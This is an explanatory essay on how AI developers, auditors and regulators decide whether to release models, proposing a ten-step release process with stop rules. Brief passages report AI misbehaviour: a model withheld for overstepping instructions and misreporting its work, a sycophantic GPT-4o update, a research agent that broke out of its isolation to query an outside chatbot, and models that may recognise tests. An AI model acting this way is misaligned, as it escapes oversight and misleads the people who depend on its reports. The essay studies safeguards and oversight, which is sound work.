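The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary commitments, dates from 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will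 check. The accord could still bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

### What outside testers get

Limited access to a model, including limited time, weakens an outside test. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A test that short can miss dangerous abilities, since just one of Astra's attacks, on a browser, took 41 hours.

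The Code also calls for testers to have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide dangerous knowledge. For example, a model might answer 90% of dangerous questions correctly without safeguards but only 2% in its public version. Comparing the two results shows the developer that the public version's safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A tester who saw only the public version could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

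Some government testers have had this kind of access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI, the British institute, unreleased safeguards, the reasoning of its safety monitors, and versions of its models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer, and found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These tests helped OpenAI repair its safeguards but gave neither government a say in the release.

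Access to the model's reasoning can also change the result, and may help explain why OpenAI found jailbreaks in Astra's complete system that outside companies had missed. However, developers have reason to limit evaluators' access, because detailed reasoning could help a competitor copy the model and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked. The Code therefore lets developers impose security measures on evaluators.

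The last condition is freedom to publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, which METR said was not true of its other reports. Readers cannot easily rule out that OpenAI changed the findings, though the approval requirement does not mean that it did.

The Code offers some protection to outside researchers who study a model after release. The developer may not retaliate against those who follow its rules, and may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or six weeks. That is still a long time in this industry. OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor in October, about a month after Astra, so a fault that researchers found on Astra's launch day could have stayed private until after the successor's release.

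### What companies' own frameworks promise

Both the Code and the state laws rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. One criterion was whether the company states the most risk it will accept. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

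Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The third column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding new kinds of risk |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | Few measurable limits |
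| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Little on loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | Few risk committees or internal audits |

The combined score across all areas would be 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, so the low scores are not simply a result of holding a young industry to the standards of older ones.

The lack of measurable limits matters most for release decisions. No framework set a numerical limit for safeguards, such as "jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time". Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's later refusal rate of 91.5% on hacking jailbreaks was high enough. Most companies did better at describing who decides whether to release a model and how they decide.

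All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. If several companies used such clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly, and a company could score well for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a short document that describes a model and its tests. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the documents are also out of date, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version they had scored.

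OpenAI wrote its newer Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

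### Who should decide

The developer knows the most about its model because it sees the production traffic and the model's full reasoning, and it can act within hours. Within two days of finishing the rollout in April 2025, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. An outside body probably could not have gathered the evidence that quickly.

The main objection is that the developer profits from the release and sets its own limits. The version OpenAI returned to was also sycophantic, and the company kept it for its strengths. The withholding of GPT-6.1 shows that a company can decide against its commercial interest, but it might not do so when a competitor is ahead or money is short.

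An auditor has no model to sell and can compare several companies. But it sees less than the developer, depends on the developer for access and usually for its fee, and may review a model only after its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and November 2026, so an annual audit could have reviewed most of these decisions only after customers had the models. The audit could still reveal, before the next release, that a company habitually ignores bad test results.

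Auditors also lack agreed standards like the rules accountants use to check a company's books. For example, nobody has settled how many failures in a simulated office should stop a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that scientific consensus on these risks is unstable and that developers' safety practices often do not fit established risk management.

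A regulator can compel a company to hand over evidence and can stop a release that the company wants. Critics usually object that a regulator will be slow and lack expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that the Act's computing threshold, which they thought should apply to about 5 to 15 developers, might soon cover hundreds of models. A regulator with a long queue would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

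The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that a government can also act within days. The problem there is secrecy. A government that does not publish its tests could block a model for political reasons, or approve one after a poor test, and outsiders could not tell. A regulator with this power should have to publish its criteria in advance and its reasons afterwards, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

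For most everyday faults, the developer's speed and knowledge outweigh its conflict of interest, as long as outsiders can check its record. The case for a regulator is strongest for the most serious risks, especially with open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. Yet the Code lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days after release, even for open weights.

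## A release process built from these layers

The law mostly leaves release decisions to developers, so much depends on their internal rules.

### Who decides at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research. Before a release, staff compile the results of automated tests in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to judge whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

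OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes how a model moves from research to staff use to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use.

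At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer both have to approve. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, they base their decision on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. A public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets its own analysis. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally receive the report after it is approved, but they must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

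Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which warn staff that a model may reach a critical level of ability before its next full assessment. If a model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case, and the company releases the model only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google DeepMind does not name this body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter critique, welcomes other changes in the update but calls its governance section thin.

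| | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | When outsiders must be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case depends on comparison with rivals | If a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Trust asks |
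| Google DeepMind | An unnamed internal body | Not stated | Where Google DeepMind considers it appropriate |

None of these policies gives an outsider a veto. They also focus on catastrophes, so they offer little guidance on everyday faults. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, but the 2025 framework sets no numerical limit for either fault.

### Ten steps and their stop rules

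A developer needs one process for both catastrophes and everyday faults. Each step should have an owner, and the people who run the tests should not report to the person responsible for the launch date.

| Step | Question | Evidence | Owner | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define uses and unacceptable outcomes | Who will use the model, and what must not happen? | Product plans, past incidents, advice from likely users | Product lead | Nobody can describe the worst plausible outcomes |
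| 2. Fix thresholds | How much of each outcome is too much? | Severity, expected traffic, whether the harm is reversible | Safety lead | A severe outcome has no limit or no planned safeguard |
| 3. Test | Has the model become worse or more dangerous? | Regression, dynamic and held-out tests | Test team | A result breaks a limit, or an old severe fault returns |
| 4. Forecast | How often will ordinary users meet each fault? | Replays of recent conversations | Measurement team | The forecast, with a margin for error, exceeds the limit |
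| 5. Obtain outside review | What has the developer missed? | Tests and criticism from people with enough access | Outside reviewers | A severe finding has no written answer |
| 6. Write the safety case | Does the evidence justify this release? | A structured argument with its weak points marked | Safety lead | A necessary claim lacks evidence |
| 7. Release in stages | Do the results hold for a small group? | Confirmed failures among randomly chosen users | Release manager | Failures reach a number fixed in advance |
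| 8. Monitor | What is happening now? | Traffic, tool logs and complaints | On-call engineer | A rate breaks its limit, or the monitoring itself fails |
| 9. Compare forecast with outcome | Can the next decision rely on this method? | Forecast and realised rates | Measurement team | An unexplained large error bars the method from the next decision |
| 10. Turn incidents into tests | Would the process catch this fault next time? | Records of each incident | Test team | The next release waits until every severe incident has a test |

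### Limits before results

Suppose a developer is preparing an update to an assistant that handles ten million conversations a day and can send email and book appointments. The product team wants to prevent the assistant from saying it has booked an appointment when it has not, and from helping someone break into a hospital's computers.

These outcomes need different kinds of limits. Most people can recover from a false booking, so the team might tolerate 10 per 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 a day. One successful attack on a hospital could kill people, so the team instead sets a capability threshold and decides which safeguards will be needed if the model reaches that threshold.

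The team should settle both before it sees any results. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a Critical level of hacking ability but did not specify safeguards for it. Until OpenAI specified them, it had to halt development of any model that reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that later that month the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run. The new safeguards may be good, but a company that writes its rules after finishing a model has a reason to write rules that the model can pass.

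The team should start with regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work, because they need few enough resources to run on every version. It then uses dynamic tests, such as simulated users and automated auditors, to look for new faults. The team saves its held-out tests for the chosen candidate and replaces them if it has to retrain the model.

To test for dangerous abilities, testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI treats even that result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. Thresholds therefore need a margin, such as the one Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide.

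### What a clean test can prove

The team runs 500 booking tasks and finds no false bookings. If the true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is about

p = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if none of n tasks fails, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 500 tasks, that bound is 600 per 100,000, so a perfect score cannot show that the update meets the team's limit of 10 per 100,000. Showing that would take 30,000 tasks with no failures. If one task fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs 47,000 tasks.

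Running the same 500 tasks 60 times each would not give 30,000 independent trials. A model that misreads one clinic's calendar will probably misread it every time, and a fault with a kind of calendar that isn't in the tasks would never appear.

The team can forecast the rate of false bookings by replaying recent conversations. If it replays 200,000 and confirms four false bookings, the forecast is 2 per 100,000. OpenAI's published forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so the team multiplies its forecast by five before comparing it with the limit. The result, 10 per 100,000, just meets the limit. A forecast of 3 per 100,000 would fail because the adjusted rate would be 15.

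### Outside reviewers and the safety case

Reviewers can inform a release decision only if they report before it is made. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, but does not yet require them to finish before the board and the Trust review the report. It does require that reviewers have no financial interest in the company and do not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms for their income.

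OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement with outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the company's work with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. People who see a company's systems every week can ask better questions than people with three days' access, but they may grow reluctant to embarrass the company.

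The developer then assembles the evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines this as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also include the system's operating context in their definition. If the assistant in the example gains the ability to make payments, its old safety case no longer covers it.

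The assistant's safety case might claim that false bookings will stay below 10 per 100,000. That claim depends on three others: that the replays resembled real use, that the imitation booking system behaved like the real one, and that the grader catches nearly all false bookings. Whoever writes the safety case should state what would refute each claim, and someone who gains nothing from the launch should then try to refute them.

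Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a full-scale argument of this kind about misaligned models in high-stakes settings. One of its eight main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, but it concludes from two of them only that such misalignment is unlikely, and from the other two only that it is somewhat unlikely. Several moderate arguments can justify a strong conclusion only if they are unlikely to fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken both the argument from its alignment tests and the argument from its experience with earlier models.

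OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI considers them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. It wants developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model, well before anyone proposes a release.

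### Why three layers may be little better than one

An author who combines several layers of evidence can easily overstate their strength. Suppose the developer's tests miss 20% of serious faults, outside review misses 30% and staff use misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the share of faults that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%.

Now suppose that a tenth of all faults are invisible to every layer, perhaps because the model misbehaves only in a language that none of the testers speak. Each layer still misses the same share overall, so on the other nine tenths the tests miss (20 − 10) / 90 = 11.1%, outside review 22.2% and staff use 33.3%. The share that gets past all three is then

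0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.222 × 0.333 = 10.7%.

That is more than four times as many faults. Adding a fourth layer that misses 30% and has the same blind spot would lower the figure only to 10.2%. Halving the blind spot instead, with each layer still missing the same share of faults overall, would lower it to about 6.5%.

Developers rarely know these percentages, but the comparison still shows where to spend money. If three models have already read the assistant's transcripts for false bookings, a fourth model will probably add little. A short program that checks whether the appointment is in the clinic's calendar could catch cases that all three missed.

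### Three days at 1%

At the forecast rate of 2 per 100,000, the update will produce 200 false bookings a day once everyone has it. The table shows three days at different levels of exposure. The last column assumes the forecast is too low by a factor of 21, as OpenAI's was for calculator hacking.

| Share of users | Conversations in three days | False bookings if the forecast is right | False bookings if the rate is 21 times higher |
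|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 6 | 126 |
| 10% | 3 million | 60 | 1,260 |
| 100% | 30 million | 600 | 12,600 |

The team can set two stop rules for the 1% stage. At 12 confirmed false bookings, it pauses the expansion and looks for the cause. At 30, which is the limit of 10 per 100,000, it rolls back. The chance of reaching the pause threshold is about 2% if the forecast is right and about 95% if the true rate is three times the forecast. With a forecast error as large as the one for calculator hacking, the team would expect 42 false bookings on the first day and would almost certainly roll back before the second.

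These rules work only if the monitor checks all 300,000 conversations. If it sampled a tenth of them, the team would expect 0.6 false bookings at the forecast rate and would probably see none. Checking every conversation also produces more false alarms. At one per 1,000 conversations, people would read about 300 flags, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

The users must also be a random sample. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts who notice a missing appointment and try again, but a patient who relies on the assistant may not. Three days is too short to reveal harm that builds up over weeks, so the developer should keep some users on the new version for longer before releasing it to everyone.

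### Stopping and rolling back

An on-call engineer should be able to stop a release alone, at any hour. Restarting it should require more people and a written reason. An unnecessary stop usually interrupts service for a few hours, but a serious fault may continue for just as long if the engineer has to wait for a meeting before stopping the release.

Stopping a model can take much longer than detecting a problem, as an incident at OpenAI shows. On 20 September 2026 a research agent found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes the mechanical delay, but somebody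 still has to decide to give the order. That decision is faster if a stop rule specifies in advance what evidence is enough to justify it.

The developer should keep the previous version running on a few servers and practise switching back to it. The developer should also test the previous version for any fault found in the new one, because the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was sycophantic too. If logging breaks, the engineer should pause the expansion even if nobody has seen a failure, because the safety case assumed that the monitor was working.

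Rolling back a model also cannot retrieve information that has already spread. When OpenAI's long-running model published its method for training a small language model in a contest submission, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. That leak did little harm, but a password or a patient's records could spread the same way.

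### Learning from each release

After a month, the measurement team compares the forecast with the outcome. Suppose the assistant made 8 false bookings per 100,000. This is within the limit, so the update can stay, but the rate was four times the forecast. Later forecasts need a wider margin until the team knows why. If the team finds that the real booking system often lost its connection while the imitation one never did, it can fix the replay.

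Staff should investigate incidents even if they caused no damage. According to the Japanese account, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreements. Staff should then turn every severe incident into a test.

### When the layers disagree

Adversarial attacks may succeed in 15% of tests while a forecast predicts one failure in 10,000 conversations. Both rates can be correct, so the developer should compare each with the limit for that kind of harm and release the model only if both are within the limits.

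Averaging the results would hide an increase in dangerous advice. Suppose the old version of the assistant makes a minor error in 1,000 conversations out of 100,000 and gives dangerous medical advice in one. The update makes a minor error in 500 and gives dangerous medical advice in three.

| | No minor error | No dangerous advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 99.000% | 99.999% | 99.4995% |
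| Update | 99.500% | 99.997% | 99.7485% |

The update has the better average, but it would give dangerous advice 300 times a day instead of 100. Weighting the two columns by severity would help, but the developer would have to decide how many spelling mistakes are as bad as one poisoned patient. Setting a separate limit for each severe harm avoids that comparison, because good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding a limit.

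Sometimes two results measure the same thing but disagree. For example, if a replay predicts fewer false bookings than staff have seen, the staff's experience should count for more, unless staff use the assistant in ways that customers will not.

A warning that isn't based on a measurement is harder to handle, as OpenAI found when testers felt uneasy about its GPT-4o update. Such a warning should block a release if it describes a specific behaviour that would be severe or affect many people, and if no existing test measures that behaviour. The block should last until somebody has checked for the behaviour, which might take a day for flattery. For example, if the old version praises 10% of 200 bad plans and the new one praises 25%, the gap is about four times its standard error.

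Some warnings can't be tested quickly. For example, a tester may worry that lonely users will come to depend on the assistant, which could take months to measure. The developer can then release to a small group, watch for that harm and set a date to decide again. If the release can't be reversed, the developer should wait.

A vague complaint that the new version feels worse is weaker evidence, but it deserves a follow-up if several testers make it independently. The release manager should answer every warning in writing so that a busy launch team doesn't forget one.

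### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes weights loses steps 7 and 8 of the process, so it needs stronger evidence at step 6. Suppose people's own copies of the model handle a million conversations a day and fail in 2 of every 100,000. That is 20 failures a day, or 14,600 over two years, and the developer has no way to roll the model back.

OpenAI's framework treats releasing a model's weights as a new deployment that may need a new assessment, even if the company already offers the model as a service. It also calls for testers to train the model further, as an attacker would. Google DeepMind allows open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but gives no measure for either.

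The developer can recover some of the lost evidence by offering a hosted version first, as Z.AI did for vetted partners. A few months of traffic will show how ordinary people use the model, though not what attackers can do once they have the weights. For severe misuse, the developer must therefore assume in the safety case that someone has removed the refusal training, and should not publish the weights if the model is safe only because it refuses harmful requests.

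### A first product

A new company has no past conversations to replay. It can replay public ones, but OpenAI's forecasts from an old public collection were less accurate than those from its own traffic. A new company therefore has to learn mainly from small releases, and the rule of three can help it choose their size.

Suppose 300 invited people each have ten conversations a day with the assistant for ten days, for a total of 30,000, and nobody reports a false booking. If the company also finds none in the booking records, and the conversations are roughly independent, the rate is probably below 10 per 100,000. The company could then expect at most 30 false bookings in a second stage of 300,000 conversations.

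The same calculation works at any size. After a clean stage of n conversations, the expected number of failures in a stage k times as large is at most about

(3 / n) × kn = 3k.

A company that can accept 30 failures may make the next stage ten times larger, and one that can accept only six should no more than double it. If even one failure would be a disaster, 3k must be well below one, so each stage would have to be smaller than the last and the company could never expand the release. For harms this serious, the company needs strong evidence before the first release, such as a test showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

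### Building on another company's model

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses a hosted model to book appointments. The chain cannot run every safety test itself or see how its supplier trained the model. It can read the supplier's system card, but the supplier did not test the model with the chain's instructions, calendar or patients.

The chain's main risk is an update it did not request. It should specify a fixed model version in its contract where the supplier allows this, ask for notice of changes and reports of relevant incidents, and run its own regression tests before switching. If it replays a month's 20,000 conversations with the new version and finds no false bookings, it can expect at most about three a month after the switch.

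The chain also controls the software around the model. That software can be set to show the patient "booked" only when the calendar contains the appointment, which prevents most false bookings whatever the model writes. The chain should keep a phone line staffed so that it can switch the assistant off. It cannot rely on rolling back to the old version, because the supplier may have retired it.

### Whether it costs too much

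Much of this ten-step process costs less than a small firm might expect. In 2024, Anthropic's Clio processed conversations for about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, checking the 300,000 conversations in the 1% stage would cost about $150. A stronger grader that processes tool logs would cost more, but one person could still read 300 flags in less than a week.

Experts who write held-out tests and look for dangerous abilities cost far more, but a developer can match that spending to the danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier conclusion. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. A firm that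 cannot afford to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon should instead use a model from a supplier that has done that testing.

### Whether it takes too long

Three days at 1% and four at 10% delay the full release by a week, which can do real damage if the old version is worse. If the old version makes 20 false bookings per 100,000 and the update makes 2, withholding the update from everyone for a week causes 12,600 avoidable false bookings. The developer should compare a candidate with the version it would replace, and move faster when the evidence shows that the update fixes a serious fault.

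Outside review can take weeks, and OpenAI released a leading model about every two months in 2026. Reviewers can save time by starting on a near-final version and then examining what changed. This fails if the last weeks of training change the model a lot, so the developer has to tell reviewers what it did in those weeks.

### Whether competitors make caution pointless

Anthropic accepts part of this objection. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy that had committed it to pausing when its safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

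OpenAI's framework also lets the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are better than an unconditional exception, but one careless release could still lead other companies to lower their standards.

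The argument from competition is strongest against a long pause in research, because a developer that falls behind loses influence over what happens next. It is much weaker against staging a release or delaying a faulty product. A rival's agent deleting customers' files doesn't make it acceptable for a developer's own agent to do the same, and customers will seldom change supplier over a week's delay.

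Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models on its own, so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the announcement essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed principles for legislation that would bind competitors too. OpenAI has said that it will work with other leading developers on common standards and promote international agreement on how to decide when to slow or stop development.

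### Whether the tests become a formality

A company can follow all ten steps and still release everything. Staff learn which results their managers want, and they end up writing the safety case after the decision. Auditors may not notice. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the review focuses on whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good.

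Decision-makers can make this less likely by writing down, before they see the results, what would change their minds. The company should also record how often each test has delayed or altered a release. If a test has not done so in two years, either the models were good or the test is useless, and the record alone cannot show which.

The company can check its release process by planting a fault. Once or twice a year, a few people could secretly train a version of the model to make false bookings in some situations and submit it as an ordinary candidate. They would stop it before it reached customers, whatever the reviewers decided. If it passed every review, the company would know which tests to repair. A process that caught all ten planted faults could still miss up to about a quarter of similar ones, so the company should keep planting new kinds.
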